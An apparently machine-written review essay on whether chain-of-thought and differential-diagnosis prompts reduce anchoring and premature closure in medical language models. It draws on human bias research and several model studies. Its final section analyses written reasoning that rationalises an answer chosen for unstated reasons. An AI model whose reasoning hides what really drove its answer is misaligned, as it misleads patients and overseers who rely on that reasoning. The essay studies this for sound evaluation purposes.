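# Chain-of-thought and differential-diagnosis prompting against anchoring and premature closure in language models

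## Anchoring, premature closure and the prompts meant to prevent them

Large language models now answer medical questions for patients and physicians, and their answers show two errors that researchers first described in people. Anchoring means giving an early number, diagnosis or opinion (the anchor) more weight than it deserves as evidence. Premature closure means committing to a diagnosis or plan before the available information supports it. Developers and researchers have tried to prevent both errors by changing the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to write out its reasoning steps before answering. Differential-diagnosis prompting instructs it to name and compare several possible diagnoses before choosing one.

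An invented case shows the difference between the two errors. A 58-year-old man who smokes tells a model that he has had a burning pain in the middle of his chest since lunch. "It's my reflux again," he adds, and asks what to do. Reflux, the rise of stomach acid into the gullet, often causes such pain, but a heart attack can cause it too.

Suppose that everything in the man's message, including his own opinion, supports a 60% chance of reflux. A model that puts the chance at 90% has anchored. If it still sends him to an emergency department for an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and a blood test for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), it has not closed prematurely, because the results can correct its estimate. If the model instead correctly puts the chance at 60% but tells him to take an antacid and go to bed, it has not anchored,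 but it has closed prematurely because a 40% chance of something else remains. If the man had reported only the pain, the model would have had no anchor, but diagnosing a heart attack outright would still have been premature closure, even if the diagnosis happened to be right.

*A Real Heartache* (Polevoi, 2012) reviews a similar real case, in which a 60-year-old smoker came to an emergency department with two hours of burning chest pain. The physician read the first ECG as unremarkable, the troponin test was normal, and an antacid mixture relieved the pain, so the man went home with a presumptive diagnosis of reflux. He came back two days later in severe distress and died in hospital. The autopsy found a four-day-old heart attack that had ruptured the wall of the heart. Antacids can relieve chest pain even when a coronary artery is blocked, so the relief was poor evidence of reflux. Polevoi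 thought the man should have stayed at least six more hours for a second ECG and a second blood test. Real errors are harder to classify than invented ones, and Polevoi gives this one a third name, confirmation bias, which is the habit of attending to evidence that supports a working diagnosis.

### How physicians narrow a differential

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Physicians rank the conditions, then narrow the list as evidence comes in. For the man with chest pain, the list would include dangerous conditions such as a heart attack, a tear in the aorta and a blood clot in the lung, and harmless ones such as reflux, inflamed rib cartilage and a panic attack.

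*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describes narrowing the list of possible diseases as a loop. The clinician considers what history and examination findings each disease would produce and whether this patient has them. Each new finding changes the probabilities, which suggest what to look for next. When only one or two candidates remain, the clinician verifies the leading one by checking whether it accounts for all the signs, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether there might be more than one disease. Clinicians may start treatment before they are certain, once they have reduced the uncertainty enough to choose well.

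A single finding can change how likely a diagnosis is. Most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack, according to *Acute Coronary Syndrome*, the AAFP's guide for American family physicians. Polevoi puts heart attacks and unstable angina (pain from a heart short of blood, without lasting damage) together at about 15% of undiagnosed chest pain in emergency departments. A normal ECG has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 to 0.3, meaning it is 10 to 30% as common in people having a heart attack as in people who are not. If the whole 15% were heart attacks, the odds before the ECG would be 15 to 85, or 0.18. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.018 to 0.053, a probability of roughly 2 to 5%. The pain's burning quality does not lower the probability further, since studies have not linked burning pain to a reduced likelihood of heart trouble.

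So reflux can rightly rank first on the list even when the next step is to test for a heart attack, which ranks much lower. A missed heart attack can kill, and the tests are quick. The chest-pain recommendations on Guideline Central include an ECG within ten minutes of arrival and, if the patient may be having a heart attack, a troponin test as soon as possible. A model therefore needs to choose the right next step as well as rank the diagnoses well.

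### Where the two names come from

The word "anchoring" comes from experiments with numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asking for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had seen a 10 and 45 among those who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from a given value and adjust away from it too little.

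The starting value can also come from a person's own calculation. In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate either 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 or the same product written in ascending order. Students who saw the large numbers first gave higher estimates, presumably because they multiplied the first few terms and anchored on that partial product when extrapolating to the full one.

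In medicine, anchoring came to cover impressions as well as numbers. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) reprints a definition in which the clinician locks on to salient features of a case too early and fails to adjust when later information arrives. Researchers now apply the idea to language models. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a patient with known epilepsy who has collapsed and whose ECG shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical conduction. A model that answers "seizure" has given the old diagnosis more weight than the new ECG.

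Premature closure was studied separately, in research on physicians' mistakes. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, looked for it in problem lists that physicians, residents and students drew up from three case abstracts. Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, audited real records and judged the diagnostic conclusion unjustified in 24 of 35. Other physicians had tended to accept these conclusions without question, and later decisions were based on them. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, analysed 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of them fatal. They defined premature closure as failing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis, and found that it was the most common single cause of error. Lack of knowledge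 was an uncommon cause. If that carries over to language models, a model with enough knowledge to pass every medical examination could still make this error.

Anchoring and premature closure often occur together. Newman-Toker describes a 44-year-old man whose brain biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. This was a reasonable working diagnosis, and steroids made him feel better, but steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours. Over the following months, the physicians stopped treating the diagnosis as provisional or describing it that way in the chart, and they did not reconsider it when repeated scans showed the lesions growing. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour. The physicians had closed on a defensible first impression, then anchored on it by giving it more weight than the scans justified.

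Anchoring and premature closure can also occur separately. McBee, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Context and clinical reasoning*, had seventeen medical students think aloud about filmed consultations. Some students held to a diagnosis of strep throat and discounted a new skin lesion that should have pointed them to HIV, which the researchers coded as anchoring. The researchers also found "difficulty with closure" in this group, the reverse of premature closure, in which students kept asking for more history when the case already contained enough. A pilot study with simulated emergencies, *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, found anchoring significantly associated with premature closure but counted the two separately. A prompt that reduces one may therefore leave the other unchanged.

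### How a model writes, and three prompts for one case

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its developers train it to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is a product of these steps:

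P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The man's remark about reflux is part of the prompt, so every factor in the product is conditioned on it. Later factors are also conditioned on what the model has already written. If the answer opens with "This sounds like reflux", the rest of the answer depends on those words. The model can write a correction later, but it cannot delete the sentence. This resembles the students with their half-finished multiplication, though the causes may differ.

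Reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it comes first. It can compete with the anchor, as four sentences about heart attacks would, or reinforce it, as four sentences about the man's history of reflux would. The mechanism also does not establish how faithful the written reasoning is, meaning how closely it reflects what actually determined the answer.

For the man with chest pain, the three kinds of prompt might read as follows. Each comes after his message and a list of four options: reflux, a heart attack, a clot in the lung and inflamed rib cartilage.

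- Direct: "Which diagnosis is most likely? Give the letter only."
- Chain-of-thought: "Work through the findings step by step, writing out each step. Then give the letter of the most likely diagnosis."
- Differential-diagnosis: "Before you choose, name at least three conditions that could explain these findings. For each, write what supports it and what counts against it. Rank them, then give the letter of the most likely one."

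The chain-of-thought prompt requires the model to reason in steps but doesn't specify what they must cover, so a model could comply with five careful steps that are all about reflux. The differential prompt requires the model to name at least two alternatives to reflux before it gives a letter. But all three prompts require a letter, and none allows the model to reply that the man needs an ECG before anyone can make a diagnosis. A change in wording might therefore correct how much weight the model gives the man's remark but still force it to settle on a diagnosis too early.

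Researchers use these labels loosely, so the exact wording of each prompt matters. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested a "step-by-step" prompt that tells the model to separate objective data from the patient's subjective claims before deciding. This prompt specifically warns about the anchor as well as asking for steps. Their "all-inclusive" prompt asks for all relevant medical aspects, which sounds like a differential but does not require the model to name any alternatives. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, targeted closure directly with a safety prompt that orders the model to abstain unless it is highly confident, because "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." That prompt asks for neither steps nor a differential.

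Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to produce long reasoning before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Even the direct prompt above may set off pages of reasoning before the model gives the letter. A reasoning model beating an ordinary one is therefore not evidence about chain-of-thought prompting, because the models differ in training and may also differ in size, data and much else. Zuo and colleagues had o1-mini make the diagnosis from the record of a consultation that another model had conducted, so they changed both the diagnosing model and whether it had taken part in the conversation.

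### Measuring the pull and the stopping

For numbers, the usual measure is the anchor index. Researchers put the same question many times with a high anchor and many times with a low one, take the median answer in each group, and compute:

anchor index = (median under high anchor − median under low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) uses a question about the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The prompt states that it was 68°F the Sunday before, and then that a player in a prediction game expects 60°F or, in the other version, 76°F. The anchoring index is the difference between the median answers divided by the difference between the anchors, so if the medians were 62°F and 74°F (invented numbers), it would be 12/16, or 0.75. An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that the answers moved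 as much as the anchor did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range in people, and counts a question as anchored when the index exceeds 0.4 and the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment has an index of 20/55, about 0.36.

An index of 0.75 may be no worse than one of 0.36. Suppose the model's answer is a weighted average of the anchor and its own estimate, which here is last Sunday's 68. With a weight of 0.75 on the anchor, the answers are 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 68 = 62 and 0.75 × 76 + 0.25 × 68 = 74, which match the invented medians. On this simple account, the index is the weight given to the anchor. Moving towards an anchor is an error only when that weight is more than the anchor's information justifies.

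The right weight for an anchor depends on how accurate it is compared with the model's own estimate. If the two err independently and neither runs systematically high or low, the best weight on the anchor is s² ÷ (s² + a²), where s is the typical error of the model's own estimate and a is that of the anchor. If the model's estimate is last Sunday's temperature, which misses by 7 degrees on average, and a player's guess also misses by 7, the guess should get a weight of 0.5, so 0.25 of the model's 0.75 is anchoring. If the player misses by only 4, a weight of 0.75 is correct. The wheel of fortune carries no information about the answer, so the model's entire weight of 0.36 on it is error.

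Lou and Sun call a model biased when its answers under the two anchors differ significantly and in the same direction as the anchors. One of their questions asks how many upvotes a post will receive. The background hint is the forum's number of subscribers, which they class as irrelevant, and the anchors are the lowest and highest upvote counts among the last ten posts, 510 and 628. Those counts are the best evidence the question gives, so a sensible forecaster would move towards them and would be classed as biased.

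Huang and colleagues avoid the difficulty in part of their test by using numbers that can't carry information about the answer. For example, they tell the model that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then ask for the weight of a pelican. For these questions they measure relative error, the average size of the change as a fraction of the original answer. If the answer is 8 kg without the slot machine and 10 kg with it, the relative error is 0.25, above their threshold of 0.2. This measure ignores the direction of the change, so ordinary variation between runs also raises it, and they require a significant difference here too.

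A suggested diagnosis has no median, so researchers count right and wrong answers. Accuracy loss is the accuracy without the suggestion minus the accuracy with it. If a model gets 75 of 100 cases right when the patient offers no opinion and 60 right when the patient insists on a wrong diagnosis, the loss is 15 percentage points. The bias-aligned error share is the proportion of errors made with the suggestion that match it. If 26 of the 40 errors in this example match, the share is 65%. With four options, three of them wrong, errors spread at random would match about 33% of the time.

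That 33% baseline is too low for the study that defined the measure. Zuo and colleagues had a model score the wrong options for plausibility and gave the simulated patient the most misleading one. Errors would gather on that option even if the patient never mentioned it. A fairer baseline is the share of errors that fall on the same option when the patient has no opinion. If that were 12 of 25, or 48%, the suggestion would have added 17 points to the share rather than 32. The simulated patients are also always wrong by design, while real patients who blame reflux are often right. Accuracy loss therefore measures the harm from following bad suggestions but not the benefit from following good ones.

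Handler and colleagues measure premature closure by the false-action rate, which is how often a model picks an option when none is correct and it could have abstained. They delete the right answer from multiple-choice questions and keep the wrong ones. A model that picks a wrong answer in 35 of 50 such questions has a false-action rate of 70%. Because a model that always abstained would score zero and be useless, they also include intact questions and report accuracy on those. These questions still differ from the case of the man with chest pain, where the right answer is on the list but the ECG is missing. For open-ended conversations like his, they use a looser test in which another language model judges whether the reply gave confident guidance when it should have asked a question, admitted uncertainty or sent the patient to hospital.

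## The view that naming alternatives loosens the first impression

The case for these prompts rests on the idea that a first impression is powerful because nothing competes with it. If a model has to name other diagnoses and assess the evidence for each, it should give the first one less weight. Psychologists made the same argument about people decades earlier and tested it on students, car mechanics and, later, physicians.

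### Why arguing against an anchor should weaken it

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that anchors work by changing which facts come to mind, an account they call selective accessibility. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, apply it to the wheel of fortune. Someone asked whether the African share of United Nations members is above or below 65% first considers whether it could be 65% and looks for facts that would fit, such as the size of the continent. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when she makes her own estimate, so it comes out high. The facts she recalls can be one-sided even if she knows that the wheel is random.

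One experiment tested for these facts directly. One group of participants judged whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and another group made the same judgement about 20,000 marks. Both groups then saw strings of letters and quickly decided whether each was a word. The 40,000 group recognised words associated with expensive cars, such as "Mercedes", faster than the 20,000 group did, and words associated with cheap cars, such as "VW", more slowly.

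The account also explains why warnings do so little to reduce anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues report that anchoring persists even when people know about it and which way it will push them. A warned person may suspect that her estimate is too high, but she still has in mind only the facts that made it high. Asking her why the anchor might be wrong, which psychologists call considering the opposite, would bring the missing facts to mind.

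Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, had already tested that strategy on other biases. One experiment examined how people take in new evidence on a social issue, and the other how they test a first impression of someone's personality. Across the two experiments, they told some of the 150 participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility prominent. Both methods reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair and unbiased did.

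The best-known test on anchoring took place in garages and car dealerships. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, sent an experimenter with a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks or, to the other half, 5,000 marks, and asked each expert what it was worth. Before half of them answered, he added that a friend thought his figure was too high (or too low) and asked what argued against it. The average valuations, in marks, were:

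| Owner's figure | No counterarguments | With counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1,043 | 347 |

Counterarguments cut the gap by two-thirds, with the anchor index, calculated from means instead of medians, falling from 0.47 to 0.16. The experts had years of experience and the car in front of them, so the result is encouraging for anyone hoping to help physicians. But the friend's view was a second opinion pointing away from the anchor, and some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from the experts' own arguments. Among experts who heard the high figure, those who gave more counterarguments tended to give lower valuations. This suggests that the arguments mattered, though the correlation was modest (−0.39) and fell just short of significance.

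A second experiment removed the friend and used random anchors. Thirty-one students compared the chances of two political events with 20% or 80%, then listed three arguments that the event would happen, three that it would not, or none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, but the gap between the high and low anchors did not shrink significantly. Arguments against the event lowered estimates from 0.37 standard deviations above the average to 0.26 below it for students with the 80% anchor, and from 0.39 below to 0.67 below for those with the 20% anchor.

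Arguing against an anchor therefore works more by pushing the judgement the other way than by removing the anchor's influence. This helps when the anchor is wrong but does harm when it is right, and Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement. A physician who lists only reasons against reflux will sometimes talk herself out of a correct diagnosis. This favours a full differential, which tests every candidate against the evidence, over a simple instruction to doubt the first idea.

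The theory has held up less well than the technique. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat a result from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, the paper that reported the German-car experiment. They found no evidence of selective accessibility in four experiments with an existing test for it or in a fifth with a different method, though anchoring itself remained robust. Counterarguments may still help people, but without a secure explanation of why, it is harder to predict whether they will help language models, which work so differently.

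### Physicians who compared diagnoses and physicians who learned about bias

The closest medical equivalent of considering the opposite is reflection, in which a physician goes back over the findings of a case in a structured way. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested it on 36 residents in Rotterdam. They studied availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The residents first assessed the diagnoses in six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different correct diagnoses. Finally, they used reflection to diagnose those four again.

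On the quick round, second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others, which suggests that the earlier cases had misled them. Reflection raised their lookalike score to 2.03. First-year residents showed no such bias and did better on the lookalikes, yet reflection raised their score too, from 2.03 to 2.31. Reflection may therefore improve diagnosis even when there is no bias to correct. The residents also reflected only on their second attempt at a case, so some of the gain could come from trying the case again.

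The later study *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) used the same method with 117 residents but did not induce the bias. Residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach correct diagnoses and 129 to reach wrong ones, which fits poorly with the idea that slowing down helps. The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites a study of dengue fever cases in which reflection did not always correct the misdiagnosis.

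Teaching physicians about bias has been less successful still. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave medical students a 90-minute seminar on cognitive forcing strategies, which are routines for noticing and countering a possible bias. One bias the seminar covered was a form of premature closure in which a physician stops searching after finding an obvious diagnosis. More than three weeks later, the students took a test that included cases with two correct diagnoses. Of the 145 trained students, 52% looked for a second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the 46 controls. In cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the correct, uncommon one.

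The trial was not randomised. The first eight groups of students to pass through the department received the seminar, and the next three served as controls. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a benefit of less than about 20 percentage points. The seminar differed from a prompt because students had to remember the strategy weeks later and recognise for themselves that a case called for it, whereas a prompt gives the instruction at the moment of diagnosis.

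A checklist is closer to a prompt, but it did not help either. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomised doctors and medical students to solve ten online cases with or without a checklist whose items included considering the opposite. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1, a difference easily explained by chance. About three-quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left 76 participants when the design called for about 168. The checklist group took hardly any longer over the cases, so many may have clicked through the checklist. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students solved the cases aloud, most of them with the checklist. Considering the opposite did not necessarily make their diagnoses more accurate, but O'Sullivan and Schofield judged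 their plans to be safer, which could matter more than accuracy for the man with chest pain.

A physician's knowledge of the competing diseases may matter more than her knowledge of bias. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) had 91 Brazilian residents compare and contrast alternative diagnoses for either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents later saw a case of one disease and then a similar case of another. According to a summary of the trial, those who had not practised on that group of diseases were twice as likely to repeat the first diagnosis wrongly. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) similarly conclude in their review, *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge brings small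 but consistent benefits. These sources are not wholly independent, since Norman and Sherbino worked on both the review and the seminar trial, and Mamede is also an author of the review.

The human evidence suggests that asking a model to compare particular diseases on particular findings may work better than telling it to beware of anchoring, because the request resembles the exercises that had some success and the instruction resembles the warnings and seminars that failed.

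### The same argument for a model

A language model does not search its memory as a person does, but what it has already written influences its answer, and the advocates' argument rests on that. Under a differential prompt, the model has written a list of rival diagnoses and a comparison of how well the findings fit each one. When it finally chooses, the probability of each option is no longer

P(choice | case, anchor)

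but

P(choice | case, anchor, list, comparison).

The anchor is still in the model's context, but the context now also includes the alternatives and the evidence for them, much as the mechanics had their own counterarguments fresh in mind.

This view assumes that the model will include the right diagnosis in its list. If it does so in 90% of cases, and then picks that diagnosis in 80% of those, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, ignoring the rare cases where the model picks a diagnosis it did not list. A longer list might raise the 90% but lower the 80%, because it gives the model more wrong answers to choose from. The view also assumes that comparing the listed diagnoses affects which one the model picks. If the model would have picked the same answer whatever it wrote, the list makes the reply longer without changing its accuracy.

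For the man with chest pain, a good comparison could start with this prompt: "Name four conditions that could explain this. For each, write the evidence against it, and how often someone with that condition would send the same message. Then say what he should do now." The model might list reflux, a heart attack, a clot in the lung and inflamed rib cartilage. It can write that inflamed cartilage usually causes sharp pain and a spot that is sore to press, while this man describes burning. It can count the lack of any mention of breathlessness against a clot, though nobody has asked him about it. It should find no evidence against a heart attack.

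The question about how often someone would send the same message addresses the anchor directly. In the invented case, a sound reading of the whole message gives reflux a probability of 60%, or odds of 60/40 = 1.5. Many people having a heart attack have had reflux before, so suppose that men with reflux are only twice as likely to say "It's my reflux again" as men whose pain has another cause. Without the remark, the odds would then be 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. The anchored model put reflux at 90%, or odds of 9, so it must have treated the remark as 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 times as common in men with reflux. If a model has already written "twice as common", that estimate gives it a reason to answer 60% instead of 90%.

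Reflux is still the most likely diagnosis, at 60%. But the comparison produced no evidence against a heart attack, so the model should recommend an ECG and a troponin test for the man.

The comparison can also go wrong. The model might write that burning pain after a meal points away from the heart, which sounds sensible but is false. Or it might compare the diagnoses correctly and still recommend an antacid.

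### Four prompts modelled on clinical reasoning

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, put the idea to an early test. They expected models to diagnose better if the prompt imitated the way physicians think, and compared an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with four clinical ones:

- The differential-diagnosis prompt told the model to build a differential step by step and then work out the answer from it.
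- The intuitive prompt told it to rely on associations between diseases and their symptoms, signs and laboratory results.
- The analytic prompt told it to reason from the physiology or biochemistry of the illness.
- The Bayesian prompt told it to start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of the history.

All five prompts included the same two example cases, each with an answer worked out in the relevant style. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The main test used 518 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, with the answer options removed so that the model had to produce the diagnosis itself. (Technical errors reduced this to 498 for GPT-4.) GPT-4 also attempted about 300 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), with the ordinary and differential prompts only. Physicians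 who did not know which prompt had produced an answer graded it. The proportions correct were:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, MedQA | GPT-4, MedQA | GPT-4, NEJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 46% | 76% | 38% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% | 34% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% | – |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% | – |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% | – |

The differential and analytic prompts both made GPT-3.5 significantly worse. For GPT-4, none of the differences was significant. On the NEJM cases, the differential prompt scored about four points lower, with a confidence interval from 11.4 points lower to 2.1 points higher, so a large benefit there is unlikely. Ordinary chain-of-thought did seem to help GPT-3.5, which scored only 31% without it. But the prompt that produced that 31% also lacked example cases, so the reasoning steps may not explain all of the improvement.

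Savage and colleagues offer three possible reasons why GPT-4 gained nothing. It may reason so differently from a physician that a physician's methods don't help it. It may reach an answer in its own way and then write it up in whatever style the prompt requests. Or it may already have been doing as well as the information in the questions allowed. The last reason is plausible for MedQA, where GPT-4 scored 76%, but less so for the NEJM cases, where it got most of the answers wrong.

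The example answers may be another reason. In one, about a man with chest pain two months after a heart attack, the differential version lists six conditions, including a new heart attack, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. It then gives two findings that fit Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack, and settles on that diagnosis. It never mentions the man's normal troponin, which counts against a new heart attack, or any other evidence against the five rivals. The prompt taught the model to write a list and then argue for one item on it. According to the advocates, the comparison is the useful part, but the examples left most of it out.

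Savage and colleagues consider the readable reasoning the most valuable part of their results. Physicians checked 100 of GPT-4's written rationales and found faulty logic in 65% of those that led to wrong answers, compared with 18% of those that led to right ones. A reader who spots bad logic therefore has good reason to distrust the answer, although about a third of the wrong answers had rationales with no visible fault.

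The experiment measured accuracy and readability on models that are now several generations old. It did not measure resistance to an anchor, because nobody in these cases suggested a wrong diagnosis to the model. A prompt could leave accuracy on neutral cases unchanged and still help when a patient insists that the problem is reflux. The null result for GPT-4 therefore does not refute the advocates' view, although a positive result would have been the easiest evidence for it. Other researchers have since tried a comprehensive-differential prompt on misleading patients.

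### The effect depends on the clinical task

Physicians use a differential for more than choosing a final diagnosis. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases, each covering a whole consultation. In successive stages, the models chose from lists of options to decide which conditions they could not yet exclude, what to do immediately, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis was and how to treat it. Before each new stage, they received the correct answers to the earlier ones.

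With basic prompts, all three models scored 97 to 98% on the final diagnosis. They did much worse on the early differential, where even their best settings found only 62 to 72% of the conditions that were still possible, although the models did not have to think of the conditions themselves. This result bears directly on whether the right diagnosis reaches the list.

Chai and Zomorrodi then tried MedPrompt, which combines chain-of-thought reasoning with worked examples and repeats each question with the options in a different order. They tested one version with examples similar to the case and another with random examples. MedPrompt mostly lowered scores on the differential. ChatGPT-4o fell from 68.6% to 59.2% with similar examples and 56.9% with random ones. Gemini fell from 62.3% to 47.6% with similar examples, while Llama stayed within three points of its starting score.

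These falls are more worrying because a model's score was the share of the correct options it selected, so a lower score on the differential means it left out more diagnoses that it should have considered. Written reasoning, together with the examples, seems to have led two of the three models to rule out diagnoses too soon.

The same package improved every model's score for choosing tests. With similar examples, Gemini rose from 46.5% to 71.5% and ChatGPT-4o from 24.8% to 36.9%. Llama rose from 39.1% to 62.7% with random examples, but only to 41.8% with similar ones. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that structure helps most when a model has no good strategy of its own and gets in the way when it has one. That fits the pattern, but the scoring may explain part of it, since unnecessary tests were not penalised and a model could raise its score by ordering more.

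The sample was also small. Only 21 cases had a question about tests, and some of those were used as worked examples. Because MedPrompt combines several techniques, it is unclear how much of any change came from the reasoning steps. The results are still mildly encouraging for the man with chest pain, because they suggest that a structured prompt can help a model pick the next test once it has a sound differential. In his case, that test would be an ECG.

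### Working backwards from each diagnosis

A different approach is to build the comparison into the procedure, so that the model cannot skip it. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, designed a system called Dual-Inf that uses a language model in several roles. It works as follows:

1. A forward step reads the patient's findings and proposes diagnoses, with reasons for each.
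2. A backward step takes each proposed diagnosis and recalls the symptoms and test results it usually produces.
3. An examination step checks the reasons against the recalled symptoms, removes mistakes and adds supporting findings that the forward step missed. It flags any diagnosis with fewer than three supporting findings as doubtful.
4. The doubtful diagnoses go back to the forward step for another attempt, for up to five rounds.

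The backward step is the more relevant one for anchoring because the man's opinion about his reflux should influence it much less. The forward step starts from the patient's message, including any anchor in it, whereas in the backward step the model starts from "heart attack" and considers what a heart attack looks like.

Zhou and colleagues collected 570 short clinical notes from textbooks and MedQA and had physicians write a differential for each, with an average of 4.6 diagnoses. They used ten notes to develop the prompts and tested them on the other 560. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 53.3% for diagnostic accuracy, the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total. Its strongest competitor, which generates five chains of thought and keeps the most consistent answers, scored 47.2%. The differential prompt from Savage and colleagues scored about 45%, and ordinary chain-of-thought 44%. Dual-Inf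 also beat the five-chain method with GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Its explanations were also better, with about half as many factual mistakes as the five-chain method's among 100 samples with errors.

Dual-Inf did worse with parts removed, which suggests that the backward check helps. Comparisons with other methods may favor Dual-Inf, however, because it can call a model three times a round for five rounds and so may use far more computation than five chains of thought. The backward step also relies on the model's medical knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues warn that an error in that knowledge could spread to the final list.

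This is the advocates' best support for their first assumption, because it shows that a structured comparison can improve the list. It provides little evidence about the second, because the task ended with the list and did not require the model to choose a diagnosis or a next step. The notes also did not include a patient pushing for a wrong diagnosis.

The rule about three supporting findings could even cause trouble in an early case, because it counts the evidence for a diagnosis but not the danger of missing the disease. A heart attack that has so far caused only a burning pain might fall below the threshold, while reflux would pass because the meal, the burning and the man's own history all support it.

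## The view that written reasoning defends an answer already chosen

A model that already leans towards reflux can usually name three findings that support it, which the Dual-Inf rule treats as a sign that the diagnosis belongs on the list. Critics of these prompts argue that an anchor influences the reasoning as well as the answer, so a model told to reason will often write a plausible argument for the diagnosis it would have given anyway. This is rationalisation, meaning written reasoning that supports an answer determined by something the reasoning does not mention.

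### How an anchor can shape the argument

The advocates' case rests on the fact that the model's final choice depends on the list and comparison it has just written. The critics reply that the list and comparison depend on the anchor. If r stands for one possible piece of reasoning, then

P(choice | case, anchor) = the sum over every r of P(r | case, anchor) × P(choice | case, anchor, r)

The anchor affects both the reasoning the model writes and the answer it then chooses. When the man with chest pain says "It's my reflux again", the model becomes more likely to open with a sentence about stomach acid and less likely to open with one about coronary arteries. By the time it chooses an answer, the context contains his remark and several sentences that support it. The answer may then be firmer than if the model had replied "reflux" without reasoning first.

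Written reasoning can defend an answer already chosen without making a false statement. Suppose reflux and a heart attack start out equally likely. The man's recent lunch and history of reflux each double the odds of reflux, while his age and smoking each halve them. The four findings cancel out, so the probability of reflux stays at 50%. Reasoning that mentions only the lunch and the history multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 80%.

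Critics sometimes treat every flaw in written reasoning as the same problem, but there are at least three, and a reader has to look for each in a different way:

- Invented findings. The model writes that the pain eased when the man sat up, which he never said. Checking the reasoning against his message exposes the error.
- Selective use of true findings. The model discusses the lunch and leaves out the smoking. A reader has to start from the message and look for what is missing.
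- Omission of the real cause. The model discusses all four findings and concludes that the man has reflux, but it would have concluded something else if he had kept his opinion to himself. Nothing in the reasoning reveals this. Someone has to delete the remark and run the model again.

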